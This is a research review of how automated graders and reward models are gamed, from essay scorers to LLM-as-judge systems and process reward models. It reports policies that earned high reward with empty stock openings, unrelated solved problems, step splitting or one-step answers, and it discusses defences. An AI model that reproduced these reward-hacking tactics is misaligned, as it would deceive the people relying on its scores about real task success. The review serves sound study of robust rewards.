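| Repeat the whole response | 2.82 | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Add a restatement of the scenario | 3.12 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | +0.17 | 0.16 |
| Move it to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.73 | −0.62 |
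| Move it to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.42 | −1.33 |

Restating the scenario made responses 77% longer but did not raise their scores. On e-rater, echoing the question like this would probably have helped. Repeating the response lowered the score, which Walsh and Ivan attribute to a loss of clarity.

Stock phrases remain a small weakness. The added sentence does describe a relevant attitude, so some credit for it may be fair. Adding it also narrowed the spread of scores, possibly because weak responses gained more than strong ones. If so, the average gain understates how much the sentence helps the candidates most likely to use it. Responses moved to another question on the same skill lost marks, but they still averaged 2.38, well above the minimum, and only 13% got the lowest possible score. A candidate with one good memorised answer about collaboration could probably use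 it on several questions and still get some credit.

Writing style had little effect on scores. Walsh and Ivan had a language model rewrite each response at different reading levels while keeping the meaning. Average scores rose fairly steadily with complexity, from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex. Walsh and Ivan describe vocabulary and sentence structure as largely inconsequential, which is fair for moderate changes, but the gap between the extremes is larger than the effect of the stock sentence. Some of that gap may reflect lost content, because the simplest versions were also the shortest.

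Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test, and they studied one scorer on one assessment, used mainly for feedback rather than for admissions. They fixed their alterations in advance, whereas Filighera and colleagues used a program to search for the changes that would raise scores most. The study shows that ordinary padding doesn't work on this scorer, but a determined attacker might still find something that does.

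### Why one scorer rewarded copying and another did not

A likely reason for the difference is what each scorer learned from human marks. A network fitted directly to those marks can pick up the raters' preference for long essays without anyone choosing length as a feature. The regression in Walsh and Ivan's scorer can give weight only to the features that the language models check for. A second copy of a response contains no new suggestion for resolving the disagreement, so it gives no reason for a higher score.

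E-rater also combined chosen features in a weighted sum, and padding fooled it because writers could raise those features without writing better. The two-stage design is therefore not enough by itself. A sensible way of settling a disagreement is harder to fake, because a convincing fake would be an actual suggestion. Checking for features like this only became practical once language models could recognise them in free text with reasonable accuracy.

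The explanation is plausible, but the two results differ in other ways. One scorer marked essays and the other marked answers averaging 54 words, and raters may reward length less in such short answers. The underlying language models may also have differed in ability. A fair comparison would fit both designs to the same responses and the same human marks. Ravindran and Choi call their scorer "LLM-based" (based on a large language model) in their title, so that label is a poor guide to how a scorer works or how well it resists gaming.

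### Language models that accept empty answers

Many developers now ask a general-purpose language model to judge answers instead of training a special scorer. AI researchers do this to produce rewards for reinforcement learning, particularly when answers vary too much in form for a simple program to check. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and replies yes or no. It checks the outcome, so it is not a PRM, but its task should be easier than a PRM's because it is given the right answer.

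Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a serious flaw in this arrangement when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of stock phrases for introducing a solution, with no solution after them. The judge, the large open model Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

They then tested ten such empty responses on a range of judges, using five sets of questions in mathematics and other subjects. Some responses were stock openings and others were only a punctuation mark or a blank space, so accepting any of them was an error.

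| Judge | Empty responses accepted, on average | Highest rate for one response on one set of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained to resist | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Results varied widely around these averages. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted under 1% of the empty responses on one set of general questions but about 28% on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The larger Qwen model was much easier to fool than the smaller one. Across the Qwen family, mid-sized models judged well and made the fewest false acceptances. All of these judges are at least a year old, and current models may well do better.

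The flaw was hard to predict from the models' accuracy in judging real responses. Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human judges was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Llama 3 70B, the worst judge in the table, still reached 0.81.

Zhao and colleagues asked the Qwen models to reason before judging and took a majority vote over five attempts, but this did not reliably reduce errors. The larger model's error rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the smaller model's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge compared only the response and the reference answer, worked far better on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the larger model's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero. It helped much less on open-ended reasoning questions, where the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% and a judge often needs the question anyway.

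Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge in the last row using a method much like Ding and colleagues' best defence. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judge's agreement with people on real responses was 0.90, so the extra training does not seem to have made it too harsh.

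### The same model with a marking guide

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result for Qwen2.5-72B. The model marked short science answers with the question, a reference answer and a rubric (a written marking guide) in its prompt. When the researchers replaced the students' answers with fixed text, the model rejected more than 90% of each of three kinds: empty replies, appeals for a good mark, and imitations of a grading form. Zhao and colleagues found that the same model accepted about two thirds of the empty responses they tested.

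The two teams used different questions and only partly similar empty text, which could account for some of this. It may also matter that Zhao and colleagues asked for a yes or a no, whereas Deng and colleagues' rubric had labels for irrelevant answers and for replies that are not attempts at an answer. A model may do better when one of the labels it can choose fits the text. This is a guess, since nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

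In some of the remaining failures, the model passed over the nearly empty answer, reconstructed a correct justification from the reference answer, and gave credit for it. Something similar might explain why removing the question helped Zhao and colleagues' judges, since a judge without the question has less material for working out its own solution. Filling gaps can also be useful. When Walsh and Ivan randomly altered up to 30% of the characters in responses, their scorer gave almost the same marks, which is good for poor spellers. But a grader that can recover what a student meant from garbled text may also supply something the student never wrote.

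Deng and colleagues also found that the model often labelled irrelevant student answers as partially correct. A student who doesn't know the answer would therefore do better to write something plausible but irrelevant than to leave a blank. The model's accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five. Li and colleagues tested seven openly available language models as short-answer graders and could manipulate the results by adding text to the grading prompt.

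Telling a language-model grader to be strict, to correct leniency, can make it less accurate. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) describes a computer vision exam that 570 students took and two people marked independently. The best language-model grader was off by 1.64 marks out of 35 on average, while the two human markers differed from each other by 2.61. A short instruction to grade strictly raised the average error of 14 of 17 open models to at least 8 marks, and three of them stopped grading altogether. The errors came from two sentences about withholding credit, not from a harsh tone. A small amount of further training on about 3,900 marked examples almost removed the effect in five small models, and made them agree with the human markers at least as well as a human grader did.

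## What happens when a model is trained to please a process reward model?

A student trying to fool a scorer gets only a few attempts, but a policy in reinforcement learning may make hundreds of thousands. Each update makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever scored well. When researchers trained policies on PRM scores, some policies learned to write empty or wrong solutions that scored almost perfectly, while others became better at mathematics. The good results mostly came from training that also used known answers or limited what the PRM could reward.

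### Altering finished solutions

The most direct evidence of the bad outcome comes from Tiwari and colleagues, who studied openly available PRMs from two families, Skywork and Qwen. They first altered finished solutions to see how the scores changed. The solutions came from ProcessBench, a set of math problems and solutions in which experts have marked the first error in the reasoning. GPT-4o made and checked the alterations, and the researchers inspected the pairs of original and altered solutions whose scores differed by more than 0.5. They call the resulting benchmark PRM-BiasBench.

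It covers eight kinds of alteration. Four change only the wording or its order, so the score should stay about the same. The other four change or remove the question, or add a false assumption, and should lower the score. The table gives the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter version of each PRM.

| Alteration | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
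| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap the question for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs did well on the wording tests. Making a solution wordier, which resembles padding an essay, slightly lowered its score.

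The PRMs differed more in how they scored broken reasoning. When GPT-4o added a false assumption, such as that two unknown numbers are both greater than 20, the Qwen PRM's average score fell by 0.78 and the Skywork PRM's by 0.15. But even with the Qwen PRM, many solutions lost almost nothing, while some lost nearly their whole score.

The paper's text and table disagree about swapped questions. The text describes the Skywork PRM as reliable, with score changes clustering around −0.8, and the Qwen PRM as hardly reacting. In the table, however, the average drop is larger for Qwen than for Skywork. Skywork's average change of −0.20 is hard to reconcile with a large cluster near −0.8, so at least one of them is probably wrong. If the table is right, neither PRM gave a much lower score to a solution when it was paired with a completely different problem. The averages also depend on the starting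 scores, which the table doesn't give, because a solution that starts at 0.1 can lose only 0.1.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That conclusion fits the Skywork figures better than the Qwen ones. A PRM that measured only fluency would not lower a fluent solution's score by 0.85 when the numbers in the question changed.

The researchers also used access to the PRMs' internals to search for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. This worked very well on a small Skywork PRM but had little or no effect on the two larger PRMs.

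### Training against two PRMs

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with PRM scores as its only reward. The problems came from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each problem from the policy and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. They also tracked accuracy against the known answers.

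A policy trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM raised its average reward from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem in a set of 30. It had learned to write elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning.

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This PRM checks for errors, and the researchers used its lowest step score as the reward. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no error, so it scores very well, whereas any real attempt at an AIME problem risks a mistake. The policy that Zhao and colleagues trained ended up behaving in much the same way.

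### How much of the gain was style?

The higher rewards from the Skywork PRM could mean that the policy's reasoning was improving without yet reaching correct answers. To test this, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which were not part of its training. Rewording is meant to leave the mathematics unchanged, so a lower score afterwards suggests that the PRM had been rewarding the phrasing.

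| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of this, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to style and the remaining 0.226 to content, which here includes incorrect mathematics. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so the policy may have learned which kinds of wrong mathematics the PRM scores highly. The undeserved share of the gain could therefore be much larger than the estimated 43% that depended on phrasing.

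The estimate is also rough because the comparison does not include reworded solutions from the untrained policy, which would show how much rewording alone lowers scores. Rewording lowered Skywork scores by only 0.02 in the earlier tests, but those tests used a larger PRM and ordinary solutions.

Rewording hardly mattered in those tests but mattered a lot here because GPT-4o's earlier rewordings were not chosen for their effect on the score, while training repeatedly reinforced whatever phrasing the PRM scored highly. So even if ordinary changes of style hardly affect a PRM's scores, a policy can still learn a style that raises them.

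### Was the experiment too hard?

The set-up made failure likely because the policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems. It had little chance of earning a high reward through correct reasoning. When every attempt in a group is wrong, GRPO still reinforces those with higher PRM scores, even if they are no closer to a correct answer. Tiwari and colleagues trained against only two PRMs and describe no comparison run that rewarded correct answers, so we can't tell how much of the failure to improve came from the PRMs rather than the difficulty of the problems.

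Stronger policies can fail in a similar way, however. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using only scores from the same Qwen PRM. The model could already solve 55% of problems on MATH, a standard benchmark much easier than the AIME, but its answers became shorter and shorter until they were meaningless strings.

Ding, Lv and colleagues suggest that small penalties early in a solution add up. Suppose ten early tokens each score 0.1 below average and a later token scores 0.5 above. The penalties total 1.0, which outweighs the bonus, so training makes the whole passage less likely even if the early tokens were needed to reach the later one. A policy that stops early avoids the penalties. This hypothesis would explain why the answers shrank.

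The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports clear signs of reward hacking in an agent trained against a PRM that had learned from 10,000 recorded attempts. In other runs of the same project, the agent's success rate rose and then levelled off.

### Why DeepSeek did without PRMs

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the R1 reasoning model, had decided against PRMs more than a year before Tiwari and colleagues published their results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

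- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still found PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning it found their benefits small compared with the extra computation. When Ding, Lv and colleagues added a PRM to the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, each training step took about 81 seconds instead of 47.

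The paper gives no figures from DeepSeek's own PRM experiments, and it says these failures don't prove that PRMs can't work. The reward hacking it documents involved a different reward model, which scored helpfulness. As that reward rose, the policy got worse at programming-contest problems. The claim that hacking is inevitable therefore seems to rest more on general experience with learned rewards than on published results for PRMs.

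DeepSeek considered rewards robust against hacking if they came from fixed rules or from a language model that compares an answer with a known one. It may have been too confident in the language models, since the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run also had the known answer.

The company later returned to learned scores for mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer is not enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to find faults in proofs and used its judgements to improve proof writing. The developers alternated between improving the verifier and the writer, accepting the need for retraining that had counted against PRMs in the R1 project.

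### Training that improved accuracy

*Stop Summation* (2025) offers the most useful comparison for explaining the mixed results because Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained the same policies with different rewards. They built a PRM from OpenAI's human step labels and used about 8,000 problems from MATH. Some runs used only the PRM, some used only an outcome check, and others used the PRM on every problem plus the outcome check on a random tenth. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems.

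| Policy | Before training | Outcome check only | PRM only | PRM plus 10% known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The PRM alone did about as well as the outcome check, and combining the two did best for all three policies. Runs that used the PRM reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many training steps. The table's 49.3% average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the PRM alone looks like a misprint. The five scores that Cheng and colleagues list for it average 48.3%, which would equal the outcome check's average.

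These results depended on how the step scores were combined. Cheng and colleagues let the lowest step score determine the reward, because training collapsed almost immediately when they added the scores.

Even then, the runs that used only the PRM eventually failed. In the main run, accuracy dropped sharply at training step 270 while the PRM's reward kept rising. The policy began to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The PRM scores each step without considering what follows, so a harmless first step can score well even if the solution ends there. The table doesn't show this collapse because it reports the best version saved during training. Without known answers to check against, a developer would find it much harder to identify that version.

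It is also unclear how much the known answers improved accuracy. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the combination's lead comes from one set of problems, from the 2023 AMC competition, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0% for the PRM alone. *Logs of PURE*, the project's training records, gives average accuracies of 48.3% with 80 known answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with 8,000. More known answers should not make training worse, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The evidence that known answers prevented the collapse is stronger, because the combined run stayed stable and the PRM-only runs did not.

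*ScalePRM* reports a better result without using known answers. Its PRM critiques each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution, which is used as the policy's reward. After training, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the same policy trained with an outcome check and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. The researchers also tried a reward model that gives a verdict without judging the steps. On three of the benchmarks, training with this model led to 33.5% accuracy, compared with 41.1% for the version with critiques. Checking each step therefore seems to have helped, even though the policy got only one reward per solution.

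This success depended on strict format rules. Without them, the policy added a different, already solved problem to the end of its answer. The PRM gave full marks based on the added solution, while accuracy on the actual problems fell almost to zero. The final version rewarded a solution only if it contained exactly one marked answer and nothing after it.

### Combining a PRM with known answers

Most of the successful work from 2026 uses known answers throughout and adds a PRM for more detailed feedback. According to *VeriGate* (2026), this is because an outcome check is hard to fool if the checking program is sound, whereas a PRM can be wrong in ways that a policy exploits.

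Ding, Lv and colleagues simply add the two signals together. For every token in a step, the adjustment is

(PRM score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (outcome − group average)

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The numbers 0.5 and 0.289 put the PRM's scores on a standard scale. Suppose that half the attempts in a group are correct and that a step scores 0.4. The PRM's part is −0.35, which would make the step less likely if the PRM were the only reward. In a correct solution the outcome adds 0.5, so the total is +0.15 and the step becomes slightly more likely. In a wrong solution the total is −0.85.

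On MATH, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy to 64.4%, compared with 61.2% for the outcome check alone. A 7-billion-parameter policy rose from 69.8% to 72.0%. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the new formula. An earlier method, which adds the average PRM score to the outcome reward, reached 64.0% and 71.0%. The same PRM had reduced a policy to meaningless strings when it was the only reward.

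*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRM only to locate the first wrong step in a wrong solution. Correct steps before that step can earn a smaller reward, and everything after it earns nothing. A correct solution gets the full reward regardless of the PRM's scores. A policy could still collect the smaller reward by writing safe, empty steps, but it would always earn more by solving the problem.

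Failed solutions often contain steps worth rewarding. Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong attempts and found that 88% had at least one correct step, and that on average about the first third of the solution was correct. They also had a model attempt 30 AIME problems 32 times each. On 8 of the problems it never solved, the model found a correct answer when it restarted from the correct part of a failed attempt. However, it got 32 more tries from each of these starting points, so some of the successes might have come from the extra attempts alone.

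Liu and colleagues also support the method theoretically, using a simplified model of a hard problem with H steps and few correct routes. In this model, learning from final answers alone requires at least about 2^H/H attempts, while rewarding the correct beginning requires at most about H. For 20 steps, this is roughly 52,000 attempts compared with 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The practical benefit is much smaller because real problems are less tidy than the model and real PRMs sometimes mislocate the error. But in their experiments, the method improved on both outcome-only training and earlier methods that used PRMs.

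*BoT-GRPO* (2026) comes closest to the conditions in which Tiwari and colleagues' policy failed, since it also trained a small policy on AIME problems. Its 3-billion-parameter policy learned only when every step after the first error scored zero. With that rule, and with step scores counting for much less than a reward for the whole attempt, the policy solved about 8–10% of the problems on its first attempt. When the judge scored each step separately, or took its own earlier verdicts into account, accuracy stayed near its starting level. Hard problems and a small policy therefore don't rule out learning from step scores, although this policy was twice the size of Tiwari and colleagues'.

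The experiments suggest that a policy can learn something useful from a PRM's scores, but soon stops learning from them if nothing else limits the reward. Known answers are the most common limit, and Cheng and colleagues' runs suggest that even a small number can help. Format rules, early stopping and a narrower role for the PRM can also help. No study has varied all of these with the same policy and PRM, so their relative importance is uncertain. The policies were also small, mostly between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek's account comes from a much larger project but includes no measurements of PRM training.

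### Do the essay tactics reappear?

Some of these failures closely resemble the tricks that worked on essay scorers. The solved problem that a policy attached to its answer is much like a memorised passage in an exam essay, because both are good work on the wrong subject. The main difference is that e-rater gives a one-sentence essay a low score, whereas a PRM that looks for errors can give a one-sentence solution full marks, so several policies gamed their PRMs by writing almost nothing.

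Padding an essay has only a partial counterpart in PRM training. Wordier steps did not raise scores in Tiwari and colleagues' tests, but policies have gained reward by splitting easy work into many steps. Cheng and colleagues also saw a policy begin repeating itself at great length when they doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards. The outcome check accepted some of these repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Neither the PRM nor the outcome check prevented the repetition, but Cheng and colleagues did not show that it raised the PRM's score.

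| Essay tactic | What researchers saw in reasoning traces | Is there a counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Extra steps raised some rewards in *ScalePRM*. Wordier steps did not raise scores in tests by Tiwari and colleagues. | Partly: shown for extra steps, not for extra words |
| Fluent nonsense | A policy trained on a Skywork PRM wrote elaborate, flawed solutions that scored over 0.8. | Yes, though the solutions were wrong rather than meaningless |
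| Echoing the question | Tiwari and colleagues swapped and removed questions, but did not test copying a question's wording into the solution. | None shown |
| Stock phrases | Policies earned high rewards with an empty opening sentence, "Thank you." or an unrelated solved problem. | Yes |

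## What openings does scoring step by step create?

An essay scorer usually gives one mark to a whole response, while a PRM gives one to every step. The policy sets where each step ends, often by starting a new line, so it can change its reward without changing its reasoning. The division into steps that gets the highest reward depends on the rule for combining step scores.

### One solution under four rules

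In an invented example, a solution has five steps, four right and one wrong. The PRM scores each right step 1 and the wrong step 0. The policy could present the same work differently by splitting the right steps into 19 smaller ones or by writing everything as one long step. In this example, the PRM misses the error in the long step and judges the step correct.

| Rule | Five steps | Twenty steps | One long step |
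|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4/5 = 0.80 | 19/20 = 0.95 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Sum | 4 | 19 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Splitting a solution into more steps reduces the effect of an error if the step scores are averaged, and raises the total without limit if they are summed. Splitting doesn't help if the solution's score is its lowest step score, but under that rule a single true sentence with no content also scores 1, and the policy trained on the Qwen PRM ended up producing answers like that.

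The product looks as safe as the minimum in this table only because the scores are all exactly 0 or 1. If every step of a sound solution scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for 5 steps and 0.36 for 20. Multiplying the scores therefore favours short traces, even ones that leave out part of the argument.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured this preference in best-of-N selection. Zheng deleted one step from a solution, rescored the shortened version and put it back among 32 candidates. The test compared selection by the product of the step scores with selection by their geometric mean, which cancels the effect of length by taking the nth root of the product for n steps. The deletion changed the selected solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of PRM and question set, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. For a Qwen PRM, the difference was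 only one or two points, small enough to be due to chance. With that PRM, the two rules also selected nearly the same number of correct answers from unaltered MATH solutions, 372 and 369 out of 500.

The geometric mean brings back the problem of dilution. If one step scores 0.3 and the rest score 1, the mean is 0.79 for 5 steps and 0.94 for 20.

A developer could also use the last step's score alone. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that this worked best for PRMs trained on sampled continuations, whose scores already estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. The product and minimum of the step scores worked better for PRMs trained on human or model judgements. These findings are about choosing among finished answers, so they don't show which rule is safest in training.

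### Useless steps and the sum

In an early experiment, reported in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that adding the sum of a PRM's step scores to the reward can lower accuracy. They trained a small policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. With only an outcome check as the reward, its accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the summed step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training data and fell further in later passes.

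The policy had learned to write many short steps. On a question about the tenth term of a sequence, its solution began with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. It ended with steps containing a single word or an emoji. The total reward was 146, while a correct answer received 5 in the training runs.

Part of the problem was that the step scores were summed. The PRM reasonably gave the step "nothing" a score of only 0.13, but adding even 0.13 raises the total. That total has no upper limit, unlike the scores in ETS's e-rater study, where repeated paragraphs also earned undeserved credit but no essay could score above 6.

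Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to impose one. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step can lose reward but never gain it. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's. The last step gets nothing, because the outcome check already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. The rewards for a trace with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 are as follows.

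| Step | PRM score | Clip, with a threshold of 0.5 | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.9 | −0.2 | 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with all the reward from that point onward. Summing the Delta column from each row downward gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, so every step except the last is credited with exactly its own PRM score, and writing more steps afterwards doesn't change that credit. Step 2 gets a large Delta reward because it comes just before a bad step, but this doesn't raise its credit above its PRM score.

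With Clip and Delta together, the policy reached 31.4%, slightly above the 30.6% from the outcome check alone. When each of six models gave its single most likely answer, the combination beat the outcome check by less than one percentage point on five and did slightly worse on the sixth. Clip and Delta therefore prevented the damage, but the PRM's scores added little beyond the outcome check.

Gao and colleagues tried two more obvious remedies: dividing the sum of the scores by the number of steps, and subtracting a length penalty. Both could still give a solution that repeated its last sentence a higher reward than the original. Dividing produces a mean, which rises with every extra copy of a high-scoring sentence.

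A policy can also write sentences that are true but add nothing new. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports this happening in training where a model checked each sentence against a source text. Its remedy is to penalise a sentence according to how closely it resembles the most similar earlier one. A penalty that counted every similar earlier sentence would have penalised long arguments that need to return to the same subject.

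### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng and colleagues argue that summing step rewards is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. In their runs, training with a sum collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the policy's average accuracy was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Their PRM gave higher scores to steps that planned a solution than to steps that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan without ever calculating. Its answer to one trigonometry problem never gave a final value, although it had seven steps with headings such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value".

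For the trace in the previous table, a sum gives the four steps credit of 2.9, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.9, because each step receives its own score plus all later ones. The faulty third step gets more credit than the sound fourth step only because it comes earlier. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, and later steps receive nothing, so the credit is 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.

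They implement this by weighting each score r in proportion to exp(−r/0.1) and adding the weighted scores. In this trace, the third step gets about 99% of the weight, so the total is 0.31, close to the true minimum of 0.30.

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score also suits mathematics because one error can invalidate a proof. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) used the minimum for this reason, even though the mean was slightly better at selecting answers.

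With this rule, training lasted long enough to improve the policy, although the runs that used only the PRM still ended in empty replies. In one version, the policy could also exploit the number of steps. That version compared each attempt with the others by subtracting their average step reward once for every step, so an attempt with more steps lost more, even if its worst step was just as good.

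In these experiments a blank line marked the end of a step, and the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one example it worked through a long triangle problem as a single step and answered √545 instead of the correct 30. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by applying the subtraction to each token instead of each step, and by scaling it to the maximum permitted length instead of the response's length. A safe aggregation rule is therefore not enough if another part of the training algorithm still depends on the number of steps.

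### Four rewards, three ways to exploit them

*ScalePRM*, from December 2025, compares four ways of turning the same PRM's judgements into a reward. In the table, v is the PRM's verdict on the whole solution (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), n is the number of steps and k is the number the PRM labels correct. Accuracy is the average over three problem sets.

| Reward | Calculation | What the policy learned to do | Fix | Accuracy |
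|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | v | Append a different, solved problem | Format rules | 41.1% |
| Verdict and step average | 0.6v + 0.4k/n | Split work into more steps | None that worked | Lowest of the four |
| Selective | Verdict-based, but applied only to steps whose labels agree with it | Write more and more steps | Step penalty | 44.0% |
| Global step reward | 80% from the verdict, 20% from step rewards of +1/n or −1/n | Write everything as one step | Step penalty | 41.2% |

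The accuracies for the last two rewards presumably come from runs with the penalties, but the paper gives no formula for the penalties. That makes it hard to tell how much the selective reward itself contributed to the best result.

**Splitting work into more steps.** The term 0.4k/n is the mean from the invented example, and the policy exploited it as expected from that example. At training step 80, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. At training step 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same correct answer, and one of those steps only stated that the notation represents a number in some base.

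If every step in that solution was right, splitting steps didn't raise the score, since 19/19 and 39/39 both equal 1. Splitting raises the score on problems where the PRM marks some steps wrong, and the policy probably learned to split steps there and then did it everywhere.

GRPO can magnify the small reward for splitting steps, because it divides each attempt's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Raising k/n from 0.80 to 0.95 adds only 0.06 to the reward. Suppose every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, but half earn 0.32 and half earn 0.38 by splitting steps. The average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the two halves get adjustments of −1 and +1, the same as if half the attempts were right, half were wrong and only the verdict counted.

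The selective reward was meant to avoid penalising right steps in failed solutions or rewarding wrong steps in successful ones. But as solutions grew longer, the PRM marked few of their steps wrong, so there was little to filter out. This explains the filter's failure better than it explains why longer solutions earned more in the first place.

Other kinds of models also learn to split steps. *Break the Block* (2026) trained a diffusion language model, which generates text in blocks, to mark its own block boundaries. When nothing limited the number of markers, the model raised its reward by inserting them in the middle of single calculations.

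Padding an essay with error-free sentences dilutes e-rater's error rates in a similar way.

The global step reward created the opposite incentive, to write the whole solution as one step. Suppose the algorithm compares two fully correct solutions, one with a single step and one with 20. The single step earns 1/1 = 1, and each of the 20 steps earns 1/20 = 0.05. The average over all 21 steps is about 0.095, so the single step is far above average and each of the others is below it. Training therefore favours the one-step solution, even though each solution's step rewards add up to 1.

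A policy's step count can fall for reasons other than gaming the PRM. In *ExpRL* (2026), many responses had one step marker or none after training with process rewards and a length limit. Step counts stayed much more varied in a related model trained without the limit, so the paper attributes the drop mostly to the limit.

One of the exploited solutions gave 2.5 as the answer to a problem about a walker's speed, where the right answer was 204. It then appended a correct solution to an unrelated problem it hadn't been asked to solve, multiplying a small matrix by −½. The PRM gave the whole response full marks.

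Scoring step by step probably did not cause this failure, because a reward model that gave only a verdict, with no step labels, failed in the same way. However, that model did not fail until about training step 400, while the two PRMs were giving maximum rewards within 50 to 100 training steps.

### Could a marking scheme replace the step count?

A marking scheme fixes what can earn marks before anyone writes an answer. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) includes an expert's suggestion for marking a proof problem. One result is worth at most four marks, with one for the first part of the argument and three for the second. Proving a weaker result earns two. Someone who spreads the first part over ten lines still gets one mark for it.

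The same idea can provide a training reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used five milestones for one algebra problem, starting with choosing a workable method. The reward is

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₅m₅

where each m is 1 if the solution reaches the milestone and 0 otherwise. The weights w increase, because equal credit for every milestone could leave the policy collecting the easy early marks. Splitting or repeating a step cannot raise this total, since each milestone counts once. An empty sentence earns nothing, which is an advantage over the minimum.

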